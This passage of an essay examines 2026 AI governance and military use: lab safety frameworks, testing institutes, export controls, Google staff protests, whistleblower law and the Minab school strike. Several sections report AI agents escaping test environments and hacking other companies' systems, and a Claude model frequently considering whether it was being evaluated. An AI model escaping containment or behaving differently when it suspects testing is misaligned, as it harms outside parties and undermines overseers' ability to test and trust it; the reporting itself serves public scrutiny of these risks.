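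OpenAI had already revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025 to let it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, and it would have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly.

Government work could still weaken these frameworks less visibly. Anthropic may omit information from its public risk reports because of national security restrictions or export rules. Its outside reviewers see much more than the public does, but they can't see anything the law forbids the company to show them. If a lab's most dangerous work became classified, its reviewers might not be able to see it.

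### Does talk of national security lower the bar?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that labs are lowering the standard of acceptable risk by invoking an arms race. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry. They begin with Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later developed methods for judging the risks of nuclear power.

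Starr thought that in a democracy engineers should only estimate how likely a system is to cause harm, and society should decide how much harm to accept. For nuclear power he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of ordinary life. Nobody has set such a limit for AI, so Khlaaf and Myers West think the labs now both estimate the risk and decide how much is acceptable. The labs use competition with China to argue that the benefits of speed justify the risks.

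They also accuse the labs of "safety revisionism", meaning the use of established safety terms for something weaker. In other industries, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. The acceptable risk is set first, often as a number. For example, a system at the highest of four common safety levels may fail no more than 0.01 percent of the times it is needed. In their frameworks, the labs claim, for instance, that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a number or a clear definition. A military buyer who recognizes the vocabulary may wrongly assume that the model meets military standards.

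Anthropic's 2026 policy supports part of this criticism. The company replaced detailed lists of future safeguards with a requirement for "strong" arguments, and acknowledged that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy usually make the final decision.

The claim that national security language caused the lower standards has less support. Khlaaf and Myers West analyze what labs and officials have written, but they do not compare a lab's standards before and after it adopted such language. Anthropic's rewrite cites a race between developers, not between countries. Hegseth's statement that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment" fits their argument better, but he is a public official, so taking the decision away from the labs would not have produced a stricter standard in that case.

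Khlaaf and Myers West also treat worries about AI systems acting on their own as speculative. That position was easier to defend in 2025, before OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into another company's systems. A framework that looks for such behavior is more than a distraction from ordinary engineering, even if its thresholds are vague.

The main reply to their argument is that only states can bind every competitor, since a careful lab can hold back only its own model. Anthropic concluded that third parties would probably have to govern all the relevant developers, and that countries should harmonize their rules to avoid a race to the bottom. Khlaaf and Myers West also want public institutions to decide how much risk is acceptable. They differ from the labs mainly over whether the labs' partnerships with governments make such rules more likely.

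Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) suggest in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that labs could tell the government about models they use only internally, and in return get access to energy and help with security. Such a partnership would be a resource exchange that could strengthen a safety commitment. But a government that wants to use those models also has a reason to overlook any risks it learns about. An agreement with the US government, however strict, would also not bind Chinese labs.

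Binding government measures therefore do more than voluntary ones to address the labs' worry about competition. Outsiders have more reason to trust a measure if more of it is public and the officials in charge don't also want to buy the models.

### What the testing institutes can do

The UK's AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand models for testing. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department and also relies on voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI have given it early access since 2024, and other leading labs joined later, according to the James Madison Institute. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says CAISI tests for national security risks, particularly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons.

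Neither institute buys models for an army, so both are more independent than a military customer. But both belong to governments that are customers, and both governments removed the word "safety" from their institute's name in 2025. Narrowing the work to national security leaves out harms that matter less to a defense ministry, such as the surveillance of a country's own citizens.

The institutes publish some of their findings. In December 2026 the UK institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that, in 96 percent of cases, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better. Rost argues that disclosure cannot solve this problem, because an overseer with full access to a model may still not know how it acts when nobody is testing it. A legal right to test models would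 be less useful if the tests stopped being informative.

### The June order and the withdrawal of two models

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. It gave officials until August 1 to design a framework under which developers could give the government up to 30 days with a powerful model before releasing it to other "trusted partners", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). The 30 days therefore come before a limited release, and the public release may come later. A May draft would have allowed 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

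The order is voluntary on paper. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing". Just Security argued that Trump could not lawfully have required permits without a statute authorizing them.

Ten days later, on June 12, the administration showed that it could also stop a release through export controls. The Commerce Department used them to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled the models for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A company has little choice but to do this if it cannot reliably check its users' nationality. Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere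 might misuse advanced models, Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026) reported in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

The department lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that Anthropic had added safeguards, while Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) said it was unclear what changes or assurances had persuaded officials. If the company did add safeguards, the government made a release safer in under three weeks, something no voluntary framework had done as visibly. But the Cato Institute (2026) observed that officials had justified the controls with verbal evidence and that nobody had reported an expert evaluation. Other labs therefore could not tell from the case what would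 make a model acceptable.

OpenAI soon accepted limits without such an order. On June 26 it confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a few government-vetted organizations. It added that it did not want this to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). As with the military contracts, OpenAI's agreement is weak evidence that it was willing, because it came after a public example.

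Critics who rarely agree on regulation all described the arrangement as compulsory in practice. Cato, a libertarian institute, called it "a licensing system in disguise". The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) called it voluntary "in name only", and noted that the administration had reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also described an involuntary preapproval system.

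The order also gives a central role to the NSA, which is itself a customer. The agency is developing the classified tests that determine which models the framework covers, and its director makes the final decision. Its expertise in hacking makes it a sensible judge of whether a model is dangerous in that field, but it also has an interest in seeing the most capable hacking models before anyone else. Concern about danger and a desire for early access could lead to the same decision, and outsiders can't tell which was the reason while the tests are secret.

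### Auditors under the White House accord

The six companies that signed the September 29 accord have agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31, Reuters reported. The White House has set a deadline of January 31, 2027 for minimum standards on internal controls, according to the same report. The companies may therefore choose their auditors a month before anyone settles the standards the auditors should apply.

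The accord covers several leading competitors, which Anthropic could not achieve by changing its own framework. But it is voluntary, and its auditors report to each company's board, whereas Anthropic's own policy lets outside reviewers publish their objections, at least when it requires a review. The companies also hire their own auditors. This is normal in financial auditing, but there regulators can punish an auditor who goes easy on a client, and the accord creates no such regulator.

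The table compares these measures with the European Union's AI Act.

| Measure | Binding on the lab? | Public? | Independent of the buyer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK and US testing institutes | No | Some findings | Partly, since they belong to governments that buy models |
| June order on early access | No on paper, but labs have reason to fear refusing | The order is public; the framework and the tests are not | No, the NSA decides which models it covers |
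| June export controls | Yes | The decision became public, but little of the evidence did | Partly, since Commerce and the Pentagon both answer to the president |
| White House accord | No | The text is public; auditors report to boards | Partly, since the labs hire the auditors and the director of national intelligence leads the task force |
| EU AI Act | Yes | The law is public; much of an investigation may stay confidential | Mostly, since the Commission is not a military customer |

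### Enforcement in the European Union

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU, and fine the provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Labs can choose whether to sign the EU's code of practice, which sets out one way to comply, but the law applies to any lab that sells its models in the EU.

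The EU uses market access as leverage, much as the NIH used grants, but its power also reaches companies that take no public money. The possible fines are large enough to matter. At its sales rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would have annual revenue of about $68 billion and face a maximum fine of about $2 billion, ten times the ceiling of its Pentagon award. A lab could avoid the law by leaving Europe, but it would lose a large market.

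The Commission has not yet shown how it will use these powers. On December 4 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the law's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission could regulate a model on the market but not some of the most dangerous work before its release.

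European governments also want to use AI for defense, as France's agreement with Mistral shows, and this interest could affect how strictly the Commission acts. The law already exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so the Commission could fine a lab over a model it sells to the public but has no authority over a version built only for an army.

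## What say employees have over military work

If neither regulators nor contracts restrain a military customer, a lab's employees might still hold the lab to its promises, because the lab needs them to build its next model. Google's staff have twice publicly tried to stop a Pentagon contract, in 2018 and 2026, and succeeded only the first time.

In 2018, roughly 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-video program, and several resigned. In response, Google let the contract expire and published its pledge on weapons and surveillance. The contract was worth only a few million dollars, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. The Pentagon still got the technology because Palantir took over the work, which has since grown into a $13 billion program.

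On April 27, 2026, more than 600 Google employees asked the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified military work. They included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). About a third of the signers withheld their names for fear of retaliation. The employees argued that Google cannot monitor its models on networks cut off from the internet and would have to trust the Pentagon, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* reports that Google amended its Pentagon contract the same day.

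| | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified Gemini deal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signers | About 4,000 | About 600, later about 1,000 |
| Demand | Stop work on one drone-video program | Refuse all classified work |
| Resignations | Several | At least four in public |
| Google's decision | Let the contract expire | Signed |
| What the Pentagon did | Moved the work to Palantir | Got Gemini on classified networks |

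*Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026) reported in June that René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security, had resigned, complaining that management had "lost its moral compass". Alex Turner, the DeepMind scientist who had publicly criticized the contract's wording, left the same month. The AI researcher Andreas Kirsch and the research engineer Sofia Liguori left in October. According to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), Liguori had stopped working the day after the deal became public, using sick leave and vacation. She resigned over both the Pentagon deal and Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel.

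### Why the second protest failed

For *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Nolan (2026) interviewed current and former employees who thought they had lost much of their bargaining power since 2018. A former employee who had resigned over Maven blamed layoffs and the industry's hope that AI could replace engineers. American physicists had the same difficulty around 1970, when jobs became scarce. A DeepMind employee also told the BBC that early-career workers could replace those who left.

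But frontier researchers can still find work. Turner writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that people who leave a top lab often join another and collect a large bonus. He himself turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team. The job market may explain why an ordinary engineer hesitated to sign, but it doesn't explain well why well-known scientists stayed silent.

Google had also made it harder for employees to organize. After Maven it closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, the former employee told Nolan. But in February 2026 Turner posted a message in DeepMind's discussion channel asking the company to stand with Anthropic, and more than 125 people marked it with a heart. He wrote to them privately, and within a day or two he and a few friends had collected about 250 signatures on a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Closing the forums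 didn't prevent a protest, though it may have kept the protest from spreading through the rest of a very large company.

By April 2026, OpenAI and xAI had accepted all-lawful-uses clauses. Google told reporters it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of companies supplying the government. The Pentagon could have used other models if Google had refused, but it had a substitute in 2018 too, when Palantir was willing to take over Maven. The difference in 2026 was that a refusal would have set Google apart from its closest competitors, which had accepted the terms.

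Refusing had also become more dangerous. Turner warned Google's lawyers that if the company let the action against Anthropic stand, the government could threaten Google in every later negotiation. Google was vulnerable because it had many federal contracts and was facing antitrust cases. It signed two months after Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation, which fits this explanation. But Judge Lin had blocked the broadest orders a month before Google signed, and Google had dropped its pledge on weapons a year before anyone threatened it in public. No internal document shows what Google's executives feared.

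Secrecy probably kept the protest small. Google never announced the deal to its staff, and Turner learned of it from a group chat. Through March, senior managers had assured him that leadership would not accept such terms. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that some colleagues did not know about the letter. Still, the press had been reporting on the negotiations since February, so staff who followed the news could have acted earlier.

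All five conditions changed between 2018 and 2026 in ways that made protest harder. Two cases are too few to tell which change mattered most, or whether any one of them would have been enough. The protests also had different demands. Maven's opponents were fighting a small contract that Google had to decide whether to renew, while the 2026 signers asked Google to give up a whole category of work on the day it signed. Google's leaders had also come to want military business, and in 2022 the company won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract. Even 4,000 signatures might have failed in 2026.

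### The drone-swarm contest

Google did turn down some military work that year. On February 11, it told the government it was withdrawing from the Pentagon's $100 million drone-swarm contest, in which it had already advanced. The Next Web and Tom's Hardware reported that Google's official reason was a lack of resources, and that the ethics review's role became public only through internal records Bloomberg obtained.

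The withdrawal happened in the same job market and with the same forums closed as the April deal, so neither condition rules out a refusal inside the company. The withdrawal is weaker evidence about employee power, because the ethics review was a company process and no petition is known to have prompted it. Refusing was also easier because Google left the contest thirteen days before Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum, and its official explanation avoided any public argument about ethics.

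Reviewers could judge the drone project because they knew its purpose, but they can't do the same for a general-purpose model that the military may use for anything lawful. Turner points out that Google now asks whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms, but cannot weigh uses it never hears about. An ethics review may therefore work well on the narrow contracts that companies find easiest to refuse, but have little effect on the broad ones.

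### Turner's plan to use one executive's leverage

Turner had decided early on that a mass protest wouldn't work. He guessed that Google could manage without a hundred research engineers but not without Dean, who helped lead the Gemini project. In 2018 Dean and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had both signed a pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner hoped that Dean would threaten to resign.

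Dean did act publicly in March, when he signed a court brief supporting Anthropic along with other AI researchers from competing labs. Turner then brought him a proposal for a review body that would advise on contracts and whose members the chief scientist would choose. Google's cloud business would have had two of its seven seats, and the body could have delayed a deal by at most ten days. Executives could have overruled it, but they would have had to disclose this in a yearly report to the company's AI staff. Dean did not take up the suggestion that he lead it.

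Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy officials evaluate the 25-page plan. Some of their staff met Turner, but the officials never gave him an assessment, and Google signed the deal a few weeks later. Turner infers from the deal's lack of binding limits that Dean never threatened to leave. He calls this a guess, and Dean may have made the threat without winning such limits. Dean left Google by early August without publicly connecting his departure to the Pentagon.

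The campaign may have slowed the deal. Turner quotes a March New York Times report that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had given up a contract after the 2018 Maven protests. The researchers' support for Anthropic made some officials worry that Google might back out again. The Maven protests were therefore still affecting negotiations eight years later. They may also have given executives who wanted the Pentagon's business a reason to show that staff no longer decided whether Google took military work.

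DeepMind's promises were older than Maven. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner quotes Hassabis as saying that the 2014 agreement to sell DeepMind to Google excluded military and intelligence uses of its technology. Turner concludes that society can't rely on ethically motivated people to stand firm, and he wants binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation. Anthropic's executives did stand firm, but outsiders had no way to know in advance which company's leaders would.

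### Did pressure change OpenAI's contract?

In late February, employees of Google and OpenAI published a joint letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their leaders to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. The Decoder reported an early count of 175 signers from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* later reported more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google, and Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900 by March 10.

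OpenAI signed its agreement on February 27 anyway. Over the weekend, Altman answered questions on social media and admitted that "the optics don't look good" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). On March 2, the company announced the two added sentences on surveillance. Altman also called the deal "opportunistic and sloppy" (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*).

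Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics and hardware at OpenAI, resigned over the deal on March 7. She thought that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization "deserved more deliberation than they got". Her resignation can't have caused the contract change, because Altman had already announced it, as AFP's *OpenAI robotics manager resigns over Pentagon deal* (2026) reports. The Decoder (2026) corrected its report to say that she was not a researcher and did not lead robotics engineering, though some headlines called her OpenAI's robotics chief.

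Pressure of some kind very probably changed the terms. The contract was three days old, the law had not changed, and one of the new sentences dealt with commercially bought data, an issue critics had raised. It is much harder to say how much employees contributed, because customers were also boycotting ChatGPT, lawyers were criticizing the published wording, and Anthropic had just refused terms that OpenAI accepted. The signers had also asked for limits on autonomous weapons, which the March 2 sentences did not address.

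Google's employees gathered more signatures than OpenAI's but achieved less. OpenAI had published part of its contract, so outsiders could find the gaps and demand changes. Google published none of its contract, and its deal attracted less attention. The DeepMind researcher Nolan interviewed thought the company was hoping people had moved on.

### What employees can see on a classified network

Only people with a security clearance and a need to know may learn how a model is used on a classified network. The United States normally gives clearances only to its own citizens. Liguori is an Italian who lives in London, where DeepMind has its headquarters, so she could not ordinarily have qualified for one. The same must be true of many of her colleagues. They can work on a model for years without being able to find out whether the military used it to help choose a target.

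Even a security clearance doesn't guarantee that employees can see how the military uses a model. OpenAI says that its cleared engineers stay involved, but Anthropic could not see the risk scores that its military model recorded. Google's managers told staff that the Pentagon would have only "API access", which ordinarily means that a customer's software sends requests to the company's computers. Turner thinks this is misleading and suspects that Google installs servers inside the military's own data centers and gets no information back from them. His guess is plausible because secret networks have to be isolated from commercial ones.

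A researcher who gets a clearance also signs a lifelong nondisclosure agreement with the government. If she sees a use that worries her, she can't publish it or describe it to colleagues who lack clearances, so she couldn't organize a petition like the one against Maven. She can tell managers who have clearances, and they can complain to the customer. It is unknown whether anyone at a lab has objected in this way.

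Researchers without clearances can still publish studies of the general-purpose models the military uses, much as Cold War physicists published their unclassified work. But the open literature won't include failures that happen only in secret military use, so safety researchers could get a false picture of how a model behaves under pressure.

Secrecy may weaken a lab's safety framework as well as its use restrictions. Google's framework discusses monitoring a model's chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem, for signs of deception. This requires trained people with access to that text. Turner doesn't want Google's engineers to read military secrets, but he fears that the military won't have its own trained people to do the monitoring. He hopes it will develop them with help from CAISI, the government's testing institute. Otherwise, military uses, where a failure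 might do the most harm, could lack a safeguard that a lab relies on for ordinary customers.

### What protects employees who speak out

Employees may have to break their contracts to warn the public. Liguori told the BBC that she was not supposed to criticize Google for the rest of her life, but she spoke anyway, in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). In early November, according to Breese (2026) in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce this clause against people who criticize it after leaving, but current employees have no such assurance.

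In a similar case in 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. The law offered him little protection, but OpenAI backed down after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law. They could protect an employee who reports an agency for breaking a surveillance statute, but not one who reports a lawful use that the lab had promised to prevent. An all-lawful-uses clause therefore makes whistleblower protection less useful, because the most controversial uses may be legal.

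Some laws go further. The federal statute on defense contractors, 10 U.S.C. 4701, also protects employees who report an abuse of authority or a specific danger to public safety, but only if they report it to someone on the statute's list, which includes inspectors general and members of Congress but not the press. California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger, whether or not anyone has broken the law. But its definition of catastrophic risk, as enacted in 2025, excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it would give little protection to an employee worried about a military customer.

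On October 9, 2026, three members of Congress introduced a bill to protect whistleblowers at companies under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction, according to Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026). The bill will lapse in January unless the outgoing Congress passes it.

None of these laws lets an employee refuse military work and keep the job. DeepMind's London staff hope to win that right through a union. On November 12 the Communication Workers Union and Unite asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body, to confirm that they have enough support for a ballot. *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives the number of people who would qualify for membership as about 1,000, while *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) gives 1,200. The organizers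 told Steinhorn they want to be able to decline work on technology that could help governments kill civilians indiscriminately or conduct surveillance. Google says it has acted in good faith throughout. If the unions win, Google will have to negotiate with them, but it could still reject a right of refusal.

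## Who answers for how a model is used

A right to refuse military work would let DeepMind's researchers avoid it, but Google would still supply the model, and somebody would have to answer for what the military did with it. Herbert Mehrtens, who helped develop the concept of self-mobilization, also studied scientists who believed they did not have to answer for how others used their work.

### Irresponsible purity

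Mehrtens published his essay on "irresponsible purity" in German in 1990. In Walker's summary, mathematicians define their subject narrowly, as solving mathematical problems and the results. This definition leaves out applied work and lobbying for the profession, though mathematicians do both, so the field can seem "apolitical and amoral" to its own members. Yet Mehrtens thought the sciences exist mainly because they supply useful knowledge and potential means to power, including under Nazism.

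Mehrtens's example is how mathematicians remember Ludwig Bieberbach and Emil Julius Gumbel. Bieberbach embraced Nazism after Hitler took power and promoted an "Aryan mathematics". Gumbel, a pacifist and applied mathematician, published statistics on right-wing violence in the 1920s and later went into exile. Mathematicians remember Bieberbach as a good mathematician with bad politics. They have largely forgotten Gumbel, because they considered his mathematics less profound and his activism embarrassed them. They have no hero who combined scientific authority with responsible politics. Mehrtens also pointed out that we would be horrified if a Nazi official involved in the extermination program boasted of how neatly he kept his index cards.

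After the war, German physicists described their wartime physics as "clean" and "decent", as if correct method were a moral achievement. Walker extends the criticism to institutions, arguing that they could help carry out Nazi policies because they seemed apolitical. This apolitical pose was also useful to scientists. *Mathematicians at War* notes that writers often portrayed "apolitical" scientists as ideal brokers who could win their discipline as much autonomy as possible while keeping their innocence.

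Mehrtens condemned the combination of supplying what a project needs and denying any responsibility for it. Someone who works on a weapon because she thinks the war is just may be badly wrong, but she has given a reason that others can challenge. The concept applies to a lab that takes an army's contract and treats the consequences as someone else's responsibility, so it doesn't settle whether a lab should work for an army.

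Frontier labs seldom claim to be apolitical, and several have defended their military work as support for democracy. When labs deny responsibility for how a model is used, they are more likely to point to the nature of the product, the customer's authority or their competitors. A strike in Iran shows how well each defense works.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School, a girls' school in the southern city of Minab. It killed 156 people, including 120 children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), though other counts are somewhat higher.

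The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that at least one American missile struck the school. An American official told the agency that the military had evidence of the hit almost immediately. The New York Times (2026) reported that the school was on the same block as buildings used by the Revolutionary Guards' navy, and that its site had once been part of their base. But Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and that public information identified the school.

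Most accounts agree that the military was using outdated intelligence, but they differ on why nobody corrected it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that others missed the analyst's note and the military's systems did not communicate with each other. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Both accounts could be true, but the second is much worse for the officials because it means they knew of the risk and accepted it.

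The role of AI is also disputed. The military planned strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and targeting in one program. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. According to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), an unreleased Pentagon review found that reliance on the system contributed to the strike, along with old intelligence and cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Semafor's sources blamed people rather than AI.

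Palantir's denial and the reported findings may be compatible, because software can work as designed and still let people act on a bad entry faster than anyone can check it. For this reason, Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking only whether an AI system mistook the school for a military target is too narrow.

Claude's role is the least certain. The Decoder reports that Claude was built into Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that, contrary to early accounts, a chatbot such as Claude apparently had no decisive role in choosing the target. Even if Claude suggested 1,000 targets, the school may not have been one of them. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei said in June that he did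 not know what role Claude had played in the strike and that a human makes the final decision. The strike came one day after Trump's order to phase out Anthropic's products.

### The model is general-purpose

A lab might argue as follows:

1. A general-purpose model has countless uses, and its maker cannot foresee them all.
2. A maker answers only for uses it could have foreseen.
3. The maker therefore does not answer for what a military customer does with the model.

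The conclusion doesn't follow from these reasonable premises, because a maker that can't foresee every use may still foresee this one. The Department of War's AI strategy mentions "kill chain execution", and Amodei listed operational planning among the department's uses of Claude. Anthropic also offered Claude to the military through Palantir, a company known for targeting software. Anthropic could have predicted that the military might use Claude when choosing targets, even though it could not have predicted a strike on this school.

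The phrase "general-purpose" correctly describes a model, but it leaves out the employees who adapt that model for an army and negotiate the terms. Mehrtens noticed something similar in mathematics, where a narrow definition of the field hid the applied work done within it.

The defense is stronger when a lab has no dealings with the user. In September 2026, CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* reported that an Iran-linked adversary had used Claude to try to target American naval forces. Anthropic had not agreed to that use, and few people would hold it responsible in the same way they would for a use it had sold. But Anthropic disclosed the case itself, so it evidently thinks the maker of a general-purpose product is still responsible for watching how people use it.

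### The law and the military decide

A second defense appeals to the customer's authority. The law determines what the military may do, and commanders and elected officials apply that law and answer for the results. On this view, the supplier does not have to answer for their decisions. OpenAI draws on this reasoning when it relies on existing law in its contract, as does Amodei when he remarks that a human makes the final decision.

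The premise that officials will answer for harm is weakest when the harm is accidental. The legal scholar Crootof explains in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026) that nobody is criminally liable for a wartime act unless someone acted willfully, and that a state is not legally responsible unless it committed an internationally wrongful act. She thinks these standards are appropriate, but they leave civilians harmed by an accident without a remedy. Military contractors are also protected from product liability. A mistaken strike may therefore leave no officer, government or company answerable in court.

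Having a person approve each target doesn't guarantee much judgment either. Operators are rushed, and Crootof writes that people also tend to defer to machines. In 1988 the combat system on the USS *Vincennes* displayed an Iranian airliner with the icon of a fighter jet. The crew had contradictory data, including the aircraft's size, but shot it down, killing 290 people.

The argument also assumes that only one party can be responsible. A doctor is responsible for a prescription, but so is a pharmacist who fills it knowing that the dose is lethal. Likewise, a lab can fairly rely on a military customer's authority if it has no reason to expect misuse, but it has much less excuse if it knows that the model is unreliable for the task or that the customer has stopped checking.

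A lab supplying the Pentagon in 2026 had reason to question those checks. The Biden administration had adopted a policy on civilian harm and hired about 166 people to carry it out. Crootof writes that Hegseth's Pentagon scrapped the policy and eliminated the positions. Earlier studies had found that misidentification caused half of the civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan, so preventing mistakes like this one had been a large part of the staff's work.

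### Should a company limit an elected government?

Even if a lab shares responsibility for military uses of its model, it may have no right to decide which ones to allow. This principle underlies Hegseth's complaint that Anthropic wanted "veto power" over military operations.

The democratic argument for this position is strong. Citizens disagree about when to use force and how much surveillance to accept, and they settle those disagreements by electing people they can later remove. They had that chance with the Iran war, and O'Connor reports that even Trump and Vice President JD Vance acknowledged the war had probably contributed to the Republicans' losses in the November elections. Voters cannot remove Amodei or Altman. If a handful of executives could decide which lawful operations the military may carry out, they would be making part of the country's defense policy without having to persuade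 anyone outside their companies.

A rule that lets a well-meaning executive forbid mass surveillance would also let another refuse to help defend an ally, or withhold a model from an investigation into a political movement he supports. People who admire Anthropic's limits might object to the same power in the hands of an executive whose politics they detest. Companies also know less about an operation than the officers running it, and their investors may have interests that conflict with the country's. Soldiers who rely on a tool could die if its maker withdrew permission to use it during an operation.

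One reply is that any seller may decline a sale. Democracies do not normally require people to help with everything the government may lawfully do, and a company that turns down a contract leaves the government free to act by other means. Amodei offered to help the department switch suppliers, so his refusal is hard to describe as a veto. But this reply weakens as the number of adequate suppliers falls. If every frontier lab refused the same use, their refusals together could amount to a national policy. The reply also doesn't justify stopping an operation halfway through, because by then the customer has relied on the seller's promise.

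Another reply is that law lags behind what AI can do. When Congress allowed agencies to buy commercial data, few legislators probably expected the AI analysis that Amodei warned about. We can therefore infer little from the legality of that analysis about whether voters would choose it. This lag is a good reason for a company to set a temporary limit, but it does little to justify the company keeping its own rule after Congress has considered the question and decided. A lab that relies on this reply should also want Congress to act.

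A model's maker may also know of faults that the buyer doesn't. Crootof treats Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons as a contractor's warning that its product was unfit for that use. She thinks such a warning deserves belief because contractors usually have a strong incentive to exaggerate what their products can do. Anthropic also benefits from a reputation for caution, so its warning was not entirely against its own interests, but the government would still be foolish to ignore it.

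Outsiders can also find a model's faults. In November Vals AI, which evaluates models, reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had marked an Iranian primary school as a military target in 69 to 72 percent of simulated trials, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026). The result is not evidence about what happened in February, because it came from a newer model in a simulation, but it does suggest that a government can learn about some faults through testing, without giving the maker a say over policy. Knowledge of faults also supports only some of the limits a lab sets on use. The objection to mass surveillance would remain even if Claude could analyze Americans' purchased data perfectly.

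Together, the replies justify a supplier that states its limits before the sale, explains them and lets the customer go elsewhere, but not one that keeps a hidden switch or invents new limits during an operation. Anthropic's two prohibitions were limits of the kind the replies justify, whatever the department feared the company might do later.

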